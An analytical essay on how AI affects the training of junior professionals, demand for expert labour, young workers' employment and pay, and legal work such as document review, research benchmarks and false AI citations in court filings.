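If 10% of seniors leave each year, 80% of juniors stay and 10% of those who stay qualify, the firm needs 1.25 juniors per senior to replace the seniors who leave. This ratio doesn't depend on productivity, so a more productive firm may have fewer people but keeps the same proportions. If AI helps juniors learn faster and doubles the share who qualify each year to 20%, the firm needs only 0.63 juniors per senior. A permanent fall in the proportion of juniors could therefore mean that training has improved, though a firm that has stopped training would look the same for a while.

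### Could people train differently?

Governments or trainees could pay for training instead of the firm. Kellogg Insight mentions government grants and loans, and agreements in which trainees accept lower pay for a period after they qualify. According to Silicon Continent, Singapore refunds firms up to 90% of wage costs when they provide certified training. These measures would help with the cost, but trainees would still need something to practise on.

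Simulated cases could replace some of the lost work. A law firm could give juniors old leases whose problems it has already solved, and they could see several years' worth of unusual leases in a month. Bainbridge thought simulators were useful for rare events that the trainer knows about, and that even a primitive simulator could teach the basics. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for unknown faults has to concentrate on general ways of solving problems. The firm also can't bill a client for work on an old lease, so simulation worsens the problem of who pays for training.

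AI tutors might reduce that cost by saving senior staff's time. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 968 people who practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and coached them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, roughly enough to move an average person ahead of 84% of the group. These participants did the work themselves and got feedback from AI, whereas Bastani and colleagues' students could have GPT-4 do the work for them. The result is promising, but it doesn't show that AI can teach someone to handle a lease unlike any seen before. A reader of the Silicon Continent essay pointed out that skills are easier to teach when people can define and assess them clearly, and that AI is best at replacing those skills.

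Regular practice without AI is the most direct remedy. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. Bajaj and Sakran want trainees to handle some cases without AI, and compare this with the US aviation regulator's advice that pilots regularly fly by hand. The pilots of Flight 447 lacked that kind of practice. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are also adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement.

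Practice of this kind can take little time. If a lawyer handles 190 ordinary leases a year, and each takes an hour by hand and six minutes with AI, doing one in ten by hand gives up about 17 of the 171 hours that AI saves. Nobody knows whether one in ten is enough. The Polish doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived, and their detection rate still fell. They may have lost skill despite that much practice, or they may only have been paying less attention, in which case more practice might not help.

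Juniors could also move on to hard cases sooner. A junior who follows every unusual lease in a large firm might see more of them in a year than a senior lawyer used to see in ten. This would fit Garicano and Rayo's model, in which trainees start at a higher level. But a junior who has seen only unusual leases may not know what makes them unusual. Training would still have to include some ordinary leases, though none of these trials tested how many.

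Finally, AI may learn to handle the tail cases before experts become scarce. In surgery, for example, knowing how to open the abdomen became less necessary as fewer surgeons had that skill. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

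AI is improving much faster than surgical equipment did, which makes this outcome more plausible in other professions. Relying on it is still a gamble because training takes so long. Suppose a firm has equal numbers of experts at every age from 35 to 65 and stops training new ones. After ten years, a third of them will have retired. If AI still can't handle the tail cases and the firm starts training again, and a new expert takes ten years to train, two-thirds of the original experts will have retired before the first replacement is ready.

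## How many professionals are needed once AI does most of the tasks?

How much a shortage of experts would matter depends on how many experts clients still need. In May 2026, Dario Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Each worker would then spend the whole day on the remaining tenth and get far more done. Gans agrees that this could happen, but points out that lawyers could also end up with less work, in which case clients would need fewer of them.

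### How demand affects the number of jobs

The outcome depends largely on *demand elasticity*, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose AI cuts the labour in each piece of legal work to a tenth, and the price falls to a tenth as well. If the elasticity is ε at every price, clients buy 10^ε times as much work. Each piece takes a tenth of the labour, so employment changes by a factor of

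10^ε × 1/10 = 10^(ε − 1).

In a town with 100 lawyers, if the elasticity is 0.5, clients buy about 3.2 times as much legal work, and 32 lawyers can do it. At 1, they buy ten times as much, and the town still needs 100 lawyers. At 1.5, they buy almost 32 times as much, and the town needs 316.

The price probably won't fall as far as the labour does. Suppose lawyers' pay makes up 60% of the price, and the other costs, such as rent and insurance, stay the same. Cutting the labour to a tenth then lowers the price only to 46% of its old level.

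| Demand elasticity | Lawyers needed if the price falls to 10% | Lawyers needed if the price falls to 46% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 15 |
| 1 | 100 | 22 |
| 1.5 | 316 | 32 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 103 |

With these other costs, the town loses two-thirds of its lawyers at an elasticity of 1.5, instead of tripling their number. If law firms face little competition and don't lower their prices, the town needs only ten lawyers, whatever the elasticity.

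The labour may not fall to a tenth either. In the earlier example, AI handled 95% of the leases but saved only 59% of the lawyer's time. If the price also fell by 59% and the elasticity were 0.5, the town would keep 64 of its 100 lawyers.

Checking the AI's work also takes time. If it takes a fifth of the original hours, the labour per case falls to 30% of its original level instead of 10%. If the price falls in proportion, the town needs 55 lawyers instead of 32 at an elasticity of 0.5, but 183 instead of 316 at 1.5. Checking adds work to each case but also keeps the price higher, so it leaves more jobs when demand responds weakly to price and fewer when it responds strongly.

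The service may also get better. In Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model, workers who hand some tasks to a machine do the remaining ones more carefully, and a better service can attract clients even at the same price. If the price fell to a tenth and the elasticity were 0.5, all 100 lawyers would keep their jobs only if better quality increased demand by a further factor of 3.2.

Legal work has no single price elasticity of demand, because clients differ. A retail chain with two hundred shops doesn't need more leases reviewed just because reviews have become cheaper, but a shopkeeper who used to sign a lease without advice might start paying for it. Demand could therefore respond strongly to lower prices while new clients are arriving, and weakly once most people who want a review have one. Gans mentions bank tellers, whose history shows that demand can expand while work is changing. After cash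 machines arrived, banks needed fewer tellers in each branch but opened more branches.

Gans expects human judgement to remain a bottleneck in professional services, medicine and management, and AI to displace clerical workers more directly. The bottleneck is a reason to expect better work for the professionals who remain, but it doesn't determine their number.

### New tasks for people

The calculation also leaves out work that doesn't exist yet. *Automation and New Tasks* (Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, 2019) distinguishes the *displacement effect*, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do, from the *reinstatement effect*, in which innovation creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Automation can also make goods and services cheaper, which raises demand for the work people still do.

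All three effects appear in a simple equation:

total wages = value of output × labour's share.

In a simplified version of the model, labour's share equals the share of tasks that people do. If AI reduces that share from 60% to 40%, the value of output has to rise by 50% to keep total wages the same. If new tasks raise people's share to 50%, the value of output has to rise by only 20%.

AI is already creating some tasks of this kind. Under Cho and Sun's method, for example, experts must grade hundreds of an AI's answers before a firm can release any without review. But new tasks help workers only if people do them better than AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that displacement and reinstatement roughly balanced in the United States between 1947 and 1987, but that displacement was stronger over the next three decades. If AI can learn new tasks soon after they appear, reinstatement will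 be weaker still.

### Does AI take the easy tasks or the hard ones?

Automation also changes who is qualified for a job. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that aren't automated. Automating the easier tasks raises the average expertise that the remaining work requires, so fewer people qualify, wages rise and employment falls. Automating the harder tasks has the opposite effects.

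They illustrate this with two kinds of clerk. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, leaving them with more problem-solving. Computers also took over price calculations and stock records from inventory clerks, leaving them with more counting, weighing and stocking.

| | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
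| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To test the theory more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of tasks from 1977 and 2018. The wording had changed, so they used software to represent each description's meaning as coordinates, and treated two descriptions as the same task if their coordinates were close enough. They then estimated the expertise each task required from its vocabulary. A word counted as more expert if it was rare in ordinary English and belonged to a predictable field, such as plumbing or engineering. This measure helps predict which occupations pay more.

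Across 303 occupations, employment fell and wages rose where automation had removed inexpert tasks. The reverse happened where it had removed expert ones. The number of tasks also mattered separately, as occupations tended to shrink when they lost tasks and grow when they gained them.

Taxi drivers and proofreaders fit the same pattern. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), Autor reported that the number of taxi drivers rose 249% between 2000 and 2020, as the job no longer required them to know the best routes, while their wages stagnated. Proofreading lost simple checking tasks and gained more expert ones, so proofreaders' wages rose and their numbers fell.

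Other changes over those four decades could have contributed. Growth in warehousing might explain the extra inventory clerks, though that growth alone would normally raise their pay. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because customers didn't want much more bookkeeping, even at a lower cost. Their model assumes an elasticity above 1, which rules this out.

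If Autor and Thompson are right, there will be fewer experts once AI does the easy part of their work, and those who remain will be paid more. So even if the forecast about routine work and tail cases comes true, job losses could be large. However, their evidence is about tasks, and a job that loses its ordinary cases may change differently from one that loses its easy tasks. Their data also end in 2018, before AI could do much expert work.

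AI can also affect workers in the same occupation differently. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) estimates people's skills at different tasks from their wages and choices of occupation, then simulates automation by language models. In the simulation, office workers who were best at processing information left for other occupations and earned less, while those who were better with customers or at coordinating work stayed and earned more. These are model projections, but they show why an occupation's average wage could rise while many of its former workers earn less.

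### Have young professionals lost jobs since 2022?

The most closely watched evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. It divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

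Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

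The gap has widened, but by less than the headlines suggest. In a simple comparison, it grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported a fall of 13%, then 16% in the November 2025 version, but those estimates aren't directly comparable with the 19% because they removed the effects of changes that hit a whole firm, such as a loss of orders. In their summary of the August 2026 revision, the researchers warn that the adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to how the data is processed.

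The fall came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them losing or leaving their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI for automation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index to measure how people in each occupation use Claude. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automation. Augmentation had no clear link with employment at that age, but among workers in their forties, employment growth was 2.4 points higher in occupations with one standard deviation more augmentation.

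This pattern would make sense if AI were better at replacing the knowledge of new graduates than that of experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the first kind *codified knowledge*, which people can learn from textbooks or written procedures. It includes more than a programmer could turn into explicit rules. Occupations that rely on codified knowledge had slower growth in entry-level jobs, while those that rely on tacit knowledge had faster growth in jobs for experienced workers.

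The evidence for the first half of this explanation is weak, because the measure of codified knowledge depends heavily on how much education a job requires. Once the researchers accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the measure's link with entry-level jobs was no longer statistically significant, but the link between tacit knowledge and experienced workers' employment remained. If Autor is right that AI can acquire tacit knowledge from examples, experienced workers may not keep this advantage, at least where there are good records of what they do.

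ADP's clients also don't represent the whole economy. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 13.2 percentage points lower than in the least exposed fifth in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was 2.2 points, and the true gap could be zero. But in professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey. The ADP figures may therefore be a better guide to those industries than to the economy as a whole.

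A fall in entry-level hiring doesn't have to raise unemployment if young people find other work. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied the summer of 2026 using the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted as unemployed those graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed, so hiring in occupations exposed to AI could still have fallen sharply.

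### Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer people?

Comparing firms isolates the effect of AI better than comparing occupations, since employers may use AI very differently even for the same occupation. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms using résumés and job postings covering 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms. Junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that didn't, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors. Senior employment kept growing.

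In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024. The main comparison also follows people who already had jobs, and their pay might not change if firms reacted by hiring fewer newcomers.

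*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a later study by economists at the Danish central bank, found a clear effect on employment. It combined an official survey of firms' technology with monthly records of every wage payment. Compared with firms that hadn't adopted AI, employment at firms that first used it in 2023 was 6% below its earlier trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The entire gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time employees. Among adopters, hiring again accounted for the change, and employment fell further below trend in exposed occupations (25%) than in others (7%). Wages didn't change.

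These firms are too small to affect total Danish employment. Exposed industries did lose jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to AI adoption. A researcher using only industry-level data could therefore overstate the jobs lost to AI about fourfold.

In the United States, by contrast, firms that spent heavily on AI added staff. In *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (2026), Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, reports on a study that matched AI spending with workforce records at more than 21,000 firms. Heavy spenders' headcount grew by about 10% in the two years after adoption, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Headcount at firms that spent little did not change significantly. The adopters were already growing faster than other firms and were more likely to have venture capital, so some of this growth might have happened without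 AI. They may also have taken customers from rivals. A law firm that cuts its prices and doubles its clients may hire, while the firms that lost those clients shrink.

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tried to measure both job losses within firms and growth across them. They used résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023 to identify which tasks each firm's AI could do. To separate the effects of AI from those of firms' other plans, they relied on the fact that some firms had long recruited from universities that later produced many AI graduates. Those firms could adopt AI more cheaply for reasons unrelated to how fast they were about to grow.

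When an occupation's average exposure to AI within a firm was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years. When that exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 7.5%. Hampole and colleagues explain the difference with two tools. A basic customer service chatbot can do a little of almost every task in the job, while an automatic expense system takes over one task and gives workers more time for the others. These results support the O-ring model's idea that a professional can benefit from losing a single task.

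Adopting firms also grew faster, which offset most of the losses. The best-paid, most exposed jobs gained a slightly larger share of total employment than low-paid, less exposed ones. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost the most, at nearly 2% of their employment share over five years. But almost all of this happened before generative AI. AI that can do most of a job's tasks would leave workers with fewer tasks to move into.

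Effects across the whole economy may also be small because many workers still don't use AI for much of their work. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and found that people use it in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers had adopted it. Few occupations can therefore be close to Amodei's 90%, and we can't tell from current employment figures what would happen if they reached it.

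### What has happened to pay?

Economists expect a fall in demand for workers to reduce wages, employment or both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. Employers are often reluctant to cut pay, so wages may take longer to adjust than hiring. Their payroll data also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs.

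Edlich and Slok (2026), economists at the investment firm Apollo, found the opposite in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of Claude's use to measure exposure to AI. In highly exposed occupations, they estimate a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. But the decline was 24.3% among service workers and insignificant among top earners, which is hard to attribute to AI because people use it mainly for office work. Pay at the bottom had risen unusually fast during the labor shortage after the pandemic, so the end of that shortage may account for part of the result.

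Payroll records can also miss changes in the work. Gans gives the example of a software engineer who spends less time on documentation and more on improving a favourite tool. The engineer's salary and recorded hours may stay the same even if the actual working day gets longer.

### Interest rates, over-hiring or AI?

According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google attributed the fall in young people's employment to higher interest rates, while other critics pointed to remote work or overhiring by technology firms. Torsten Slok blamed a job market with little hiring or firing, which hurts young workers most because they need someone to hire them.

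These critics have a reasonable case based on timing. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and the decline that Frank and colleagues found in exposed occupations also began before the release.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

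| What the comparison accounts for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap in this test, but the test is weaker than it looks because it measures sensitivity using rate changes before 2020. That measure mostly reflects effects on industries that produce goods, such as construction, and may miss how higher rates affected software firms and consultancies. Better evidence is that the gap was still widening in June 2026, after rates had come down. If high rates had caused it, it should have started to close by then.

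Over-hiring explains part of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom by about November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level, which a simple correction wouldn't do. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the gap between the most and least exposed occupations, and excluding technology firms narrows it only slightly.

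The evidence on remote work is less clear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap even among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. But Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job postings, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that allow remote work in the summer of 2026.

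Education is the hardest explanation to separate from AI. Accounting for the share of graduates halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may have become less prepared for work because the pandemic disrupted their education, or firms may want fewer of them for some other reason. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, accounting for education removes part of AI's effect. Education can't explain the whole gap, because it also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees.

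More data from the same firms can help rule out temporary causes, but it can't easily separate AI's effects from those of other lasting changes in the same occupations. In the American states that use Claude most, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%, and it fell least in the states that use Claude least. AI could explain this pattern, but the states that use Claude most may also have more remote work and more technology firms. ADP's records are anonymous, so researchers can't match its clients with data on AI use.

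Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't is more direct, but a firm may adopt AI because it is already growing or because it wants to cut staff. The best evidence would come from firms that got AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, as in Hampole and colleagues' comparison of universities. If AI caused the gap, junior hiring should fall first at the firms that got it early, and in each occupation only once AI could do that occupation's tasks.

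## What has AI changed in law?

Legal work consists mainly of document review, research, drafting, due diligence, negotiation, advice and advocacy. AI has gone furthest in document review, which American lawyers have split by case for more than a decade.

### How software and lawyers share document review

In an American lawsuit, each side can ask the other for documents relevant to the dispute. Lawyers call a document *responsive* if it fits such a request, and finding the responsive ones among years of emails is expensive. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a Kansas case in which handling about 322,500 documents cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each.

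A federal court first approved software for document review in 2012. According to Decover, a legal software company, the lawyers in that case started with a random sample of 2,399 documents, trained the software in seven rounds, and then checked a random sample of the documents it had discarded. In a common method today, software ranks documents by how likely they are to be responsive, lawyers read the top ones, and the software updates the ranking based on their decisions. In cheaper versions, lawyers label only a sample, the software classifies the clear documents, and people read the uncertain ones.

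The lawyers then have to decide when to stop. They look at *recall*, the share of all responsive documents that the review finds, and *precision*, the share of the selected documents that are responsive. Nobody knows how many responsive documents exist, so they estimate recall from a sample.

Suppose a company has 100,000 documents, and its lawyers have read the top 20,000 and found 4,500 responsive ones. They read a random 2,000 of the other 80,000 and find ten more. That is 0.5%, so about 400 of the unread documents are probably responsive, and estimated recall is 4,500 / 4,900, or 92%. Because the sample contained only ten responsive documents, true recall could be anywhere from about 86% to 96%.

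If reading costs $2 a document and one in 200 unread documents is responsive, finding each additional responsive document costs $400. That may be worth paying in a billion-dollar case but not in a dispute over $50,000. American rules require lawyers to weigh the cost against what is at stake, so there is no single recall target. Ahmadia and colleagues cite litigation against Uber in which the judge required disclosure of recall but didn't set a minimum.

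Sampling only the unread documents can make recall look too high. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends also sampling the documents lawyers have read, since the lawyers may have misjudged some. If the lawyers in this example wrongly rejected 1,000 responsive documents, recall is only 76%.

Mistakes on that scale are realistic. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a test on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. A senior expert read a random 1,000 of them and judged 73 responsive. Junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered responsive. Experts aren't fully consistent either. When one archivist judged the same documents twice, the two selections overlapped by 60–81%.

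The original researchers reported that Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool that labels documents by following written instructions, reached 88% recall, against 64% for an older machine-learning tool. But junior lawyers had the final say over the older tool's selections and none over aiR's. When the juniors had the final say over both, aiR's recall was 59.5%, below the older tool's 64%. A third method, trained on only 2,000 of the juniors' decisions, roughly matched aiR when the software's labels were final. Cormack and Grossman's objection to the original comparison is sound, although they developed the third method themselves and the test covers a single lawsuit.

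Courts are now deciding how much checking of AI document review to require. Baker McKenzie's *United States early court approval for AI document review* (2026) describes one of the first rulings, in which a federal court in California let LinkedIn use aiR to review documents in July 2026. The AI made the final decisions about which documents were responsive, and people checked samples from each of its categories (DLA Piper, 2026). The judge refused the plaintiffs' request for estimates of the AI's errors because they hadn't first shown a "specific deficiency" in what LinkedIn handed over (New York Law Journal, *Court evaluates generative AI review under established discovery principles*, 2026), which is hard to show without those estimates. A day later, another court in the same district ordered a party to produce a sample for checking (Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* discusses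 both rulings).

LinkedIn had also used 25 keyword searches to narrow the collection before the AI reviewed it. Sampling the AI's decisions can't uncover documents that those searches had already removed.

Before handing anything over, lawyers also take out *privileged* documents, mainly confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. If they miss one, the other side can learn what the company's lawyers think is weak in its case. American rules let a company demand the document back if it took reasonable care, but opposing lawyers may already have read it. If the company was careless, it can lose the right to keep the advice secret.

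Suppose reading a document costs $2, missing a responsive one costs $200 and disclosing a privileged one costs $200,000. A check is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake exceeds the cost of the check divided by the cost of the mistake (c/L). Lawyers should therefore read a document the software would discard if it has more than a 1 in 100 chance of being responsive, and one the software would hand over if it has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being privileged. The same email can be safe to leave to software on one question but not the other.

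### Research, drafting and due diligence

Three tests from 2025 compared AI with practising lawyers. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports on a test of research in SEC filings. LawSites' *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) covers 30 drafting tasks. *VLAIR*, by the AI-testing company Vals AI, covers 200 questions on American law, which the lawyers answered without generative AI.

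| Task | Lawyers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research in company filings, February 2025 | 70.1% | 55.2% |
| Contract drafting, September 2025 | 56.7% | 73.3% (best tool) |
| Legal research, October 2025 | 69% | 74–78% |

In a test of legal research, AI products beat lawyers on three-quarters of the questions, by 31 points on average. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, especially where the answer depended on context or on the laws of several jurisdictions. When they won, their average margin was nine points. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) notes that the test may understate what AI could do, because the products got each question without follow-up.

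In drafting, one lawyer wrote "9%" in a clause that called for a 10% penalty, a mistake no AI tool made. AI tools also warned that a penalty clause might be unenforceable in New York, a risk the lawyers didn't mention. But only a lawyer copied a company's full details from a screenshot, and lawyers were better at working out what the client wanted.

Newer tests are harder and, unlike GDPval, have no human baseline. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 413 research questions written by practising lawyers, each with a list of points that a correct answer must contain. An answer counts as fully right only if it includes every point and its sources are real. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85% of the available credit but got only 42.9% of answers fully right. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 55.8% on Vals AI's leaderboard for the benchmark,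 so a lawyer who relied on it without checking would still get a flawed answer to about 44% of the questions.

Due diligence, in which lawyers examine a company's contracts and records before a purchase, must be similarly complete. The legal AI company Harvey built a test in which agents work through folders of documents on matters such as acquisitions. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* leaderboard, which uses 120 of these tasks, the best model meets 96.3% of the criteria overall but meets every criterion on only 27.1% of the tasks.

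*Parthenon Law* (2026) reports a median of 57 criteria per matter in Harvey's larger public set. If misses were independent, a model that met 96.3% of criteria would meet all 57 in about 12% of matters. The actual rate of perfect completion is more than twice that, which suggests that misses cluster in some matters, although matters with few criteria also raise the rate. Clustering would help a firm that could tell in advance which matters to give to a lawyer. The test doesn't show whether anyone can do that, or how often a lawyer would meet all 57 criteria.

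### What happens when lawyers work with AI

Randomised trials give better evidence about AI as an assistant, though most of their participants are students. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave law students six assignments, with or without AI tools from 2024. AI raised their productivity by 50–130% in five of the six. According to LawSites' *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the paper, AI improved the quality of four assignments but not of a confidentiality agreement, the only deal document they drafted.

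In a later trial, about 100 students summarised a body of law, some with AI and some without. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that the AI group's summaries were 50–70% better. Those students also did better when they then applied the law to a client's problem without AI, which is mildly reassuring for the training of junior lawyers.

Everyone then revised their work with AI. Weak memos tended to improve, but some strong ones got worse. This may partly be chance, since a memo that scores unusually well once tends to score closer to average the next time. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* adds that tiredness and time pressure may have contributed.

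### Negotiation, advice and advocacy

There is much less evidence about the parts of law that involve dealing with other people. In the contract drafting test, lawyers were better at avoiding unnecessary concessions, but they weren't negotiating with anyone.

The closest evidence on legal advice comes from teaching. Sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 questions that contract law students might ask, then compared answers without knowing who had written them. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that the professors preferred AI's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12% of answers by professors. This is strong evidence that AI can explain law well. But a client's lawyer also has to find out the facts, which clients often leave out or get wrong.

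*LegalWorld* (2026) tested AI lawyers in simulated lawsuits. Three models scored between 0.53 and 0.65 out of 1 on courtroom skills such as using evidence and keeping a consistent position. We can't tell from these scores whether AI is ready for court, because there are none for human advocates to compare them with. Stronger models have also appeared since.

### What makes a legal matter a tail case?

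A legal matter can need an expert because the law is unsettled, authorities conflict, the facts are unusual, or an opponent is looking for weak points.

AI performance drops most clearly when legal authorities conflict. In Drozdov and colleagues' test, models got 20.4% of questions fully right when they had to reconcile several authorities, compared with 29.9% of the others. Every model showed this gap, and the number of points an answer needed didn't explain it. But models did about as well as usual when the answer depended on whether a rule was still in force. They could search for current law, which suggests that some changes in the world, such as the end of a price index, are less dangerous when an agent looks things up.

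AI doesn't always do worst on the work lawyers would call unusual. On the Vals AI leaderboard, models average 48.8% on health law and 15.9% on family law, which is everyday work for many small firms. The family law average comes from only 22 questions, but a firm that gave ordinary divorces to AI and health regulation to its experts might have done better with the opposite arrangement.

Tests of this kind are poor measures of how well AI handles unsettled law. Drozdov and colleagues included only questions whose answers lawyers could agree on, so their test leaves out much of the judgement that clients pay senior lawyers for.

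Mistakes also matter more when an opponent is looking for them. If a brief makes 30 legal points, each 99% likely to be sound, there is about a one in four chance that at least one is wrong. That error may never matter in an internal memo, but in a lawsuit the other side's lawyers are paid to find it and build their reply around it. An ordinary lease can likewise become a tail case years after signing, when a tenant's lawyer finds a second meaning in a clause that nobody had questioned.

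### False citations

Checking that a cited case exists is among the most routine tasks in law. A lawyer types the reference into a database and sees whether the case comes up. Yet lawyers, and people who represent themselves, keep citing cases in court filings that AI invented.

The researcher Damien Charlotin lists court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. The list had about 712 decisions in December 2025, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,545 by 4 June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026) and 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. The list grew by about five decisions a day from December to June and from June to October.

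These counts include only the mistakes that a court noticed and wrote about, and nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the counts don't give an error rate. American state courts alone receive about 15 million civil cases a year, so known false citations are rare. If more people use AI, the number could stay high even if each tool makes fewer mistakes.

AI legal research tools still make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research published in 2025 that found false or unsupported statements in 17–33% of answers from specialist legal research products. In Drozdov and colleagues' newer test, 4.3% of answers made every required point but failed because a link was invalid or led to the wrong source.

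Invented cases are also the easiest errors to catch, and Charlotin has built software that looks for them. A real case that AI has described wrongly takes longer to catch because someone has to read it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who found out that a filing contained invented quotations. The lawyer deleted the quotation marks but didn't correct what the filing said about the cases. This was the head of the firm's AI subcommittee, at a firm that had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. The court imposed a $2,500 penalty.

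Other penalties have been heavier. One New York judge ended a case as a punishment for false citations, then in October 2026 ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). New cases keep appearing, which suggests that fines alone haven't persuaded people to check their citations.

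### Why a lawyer stays responsible

American lawyers must supervise the people and tools they rely on, and the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance applies this duty to generative AI. In November 2026, a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 penalties but did not penalize the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute but still broke the rules by submitting it (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). Clients can also sue a lawyer for negligent advice, even if software produced it.

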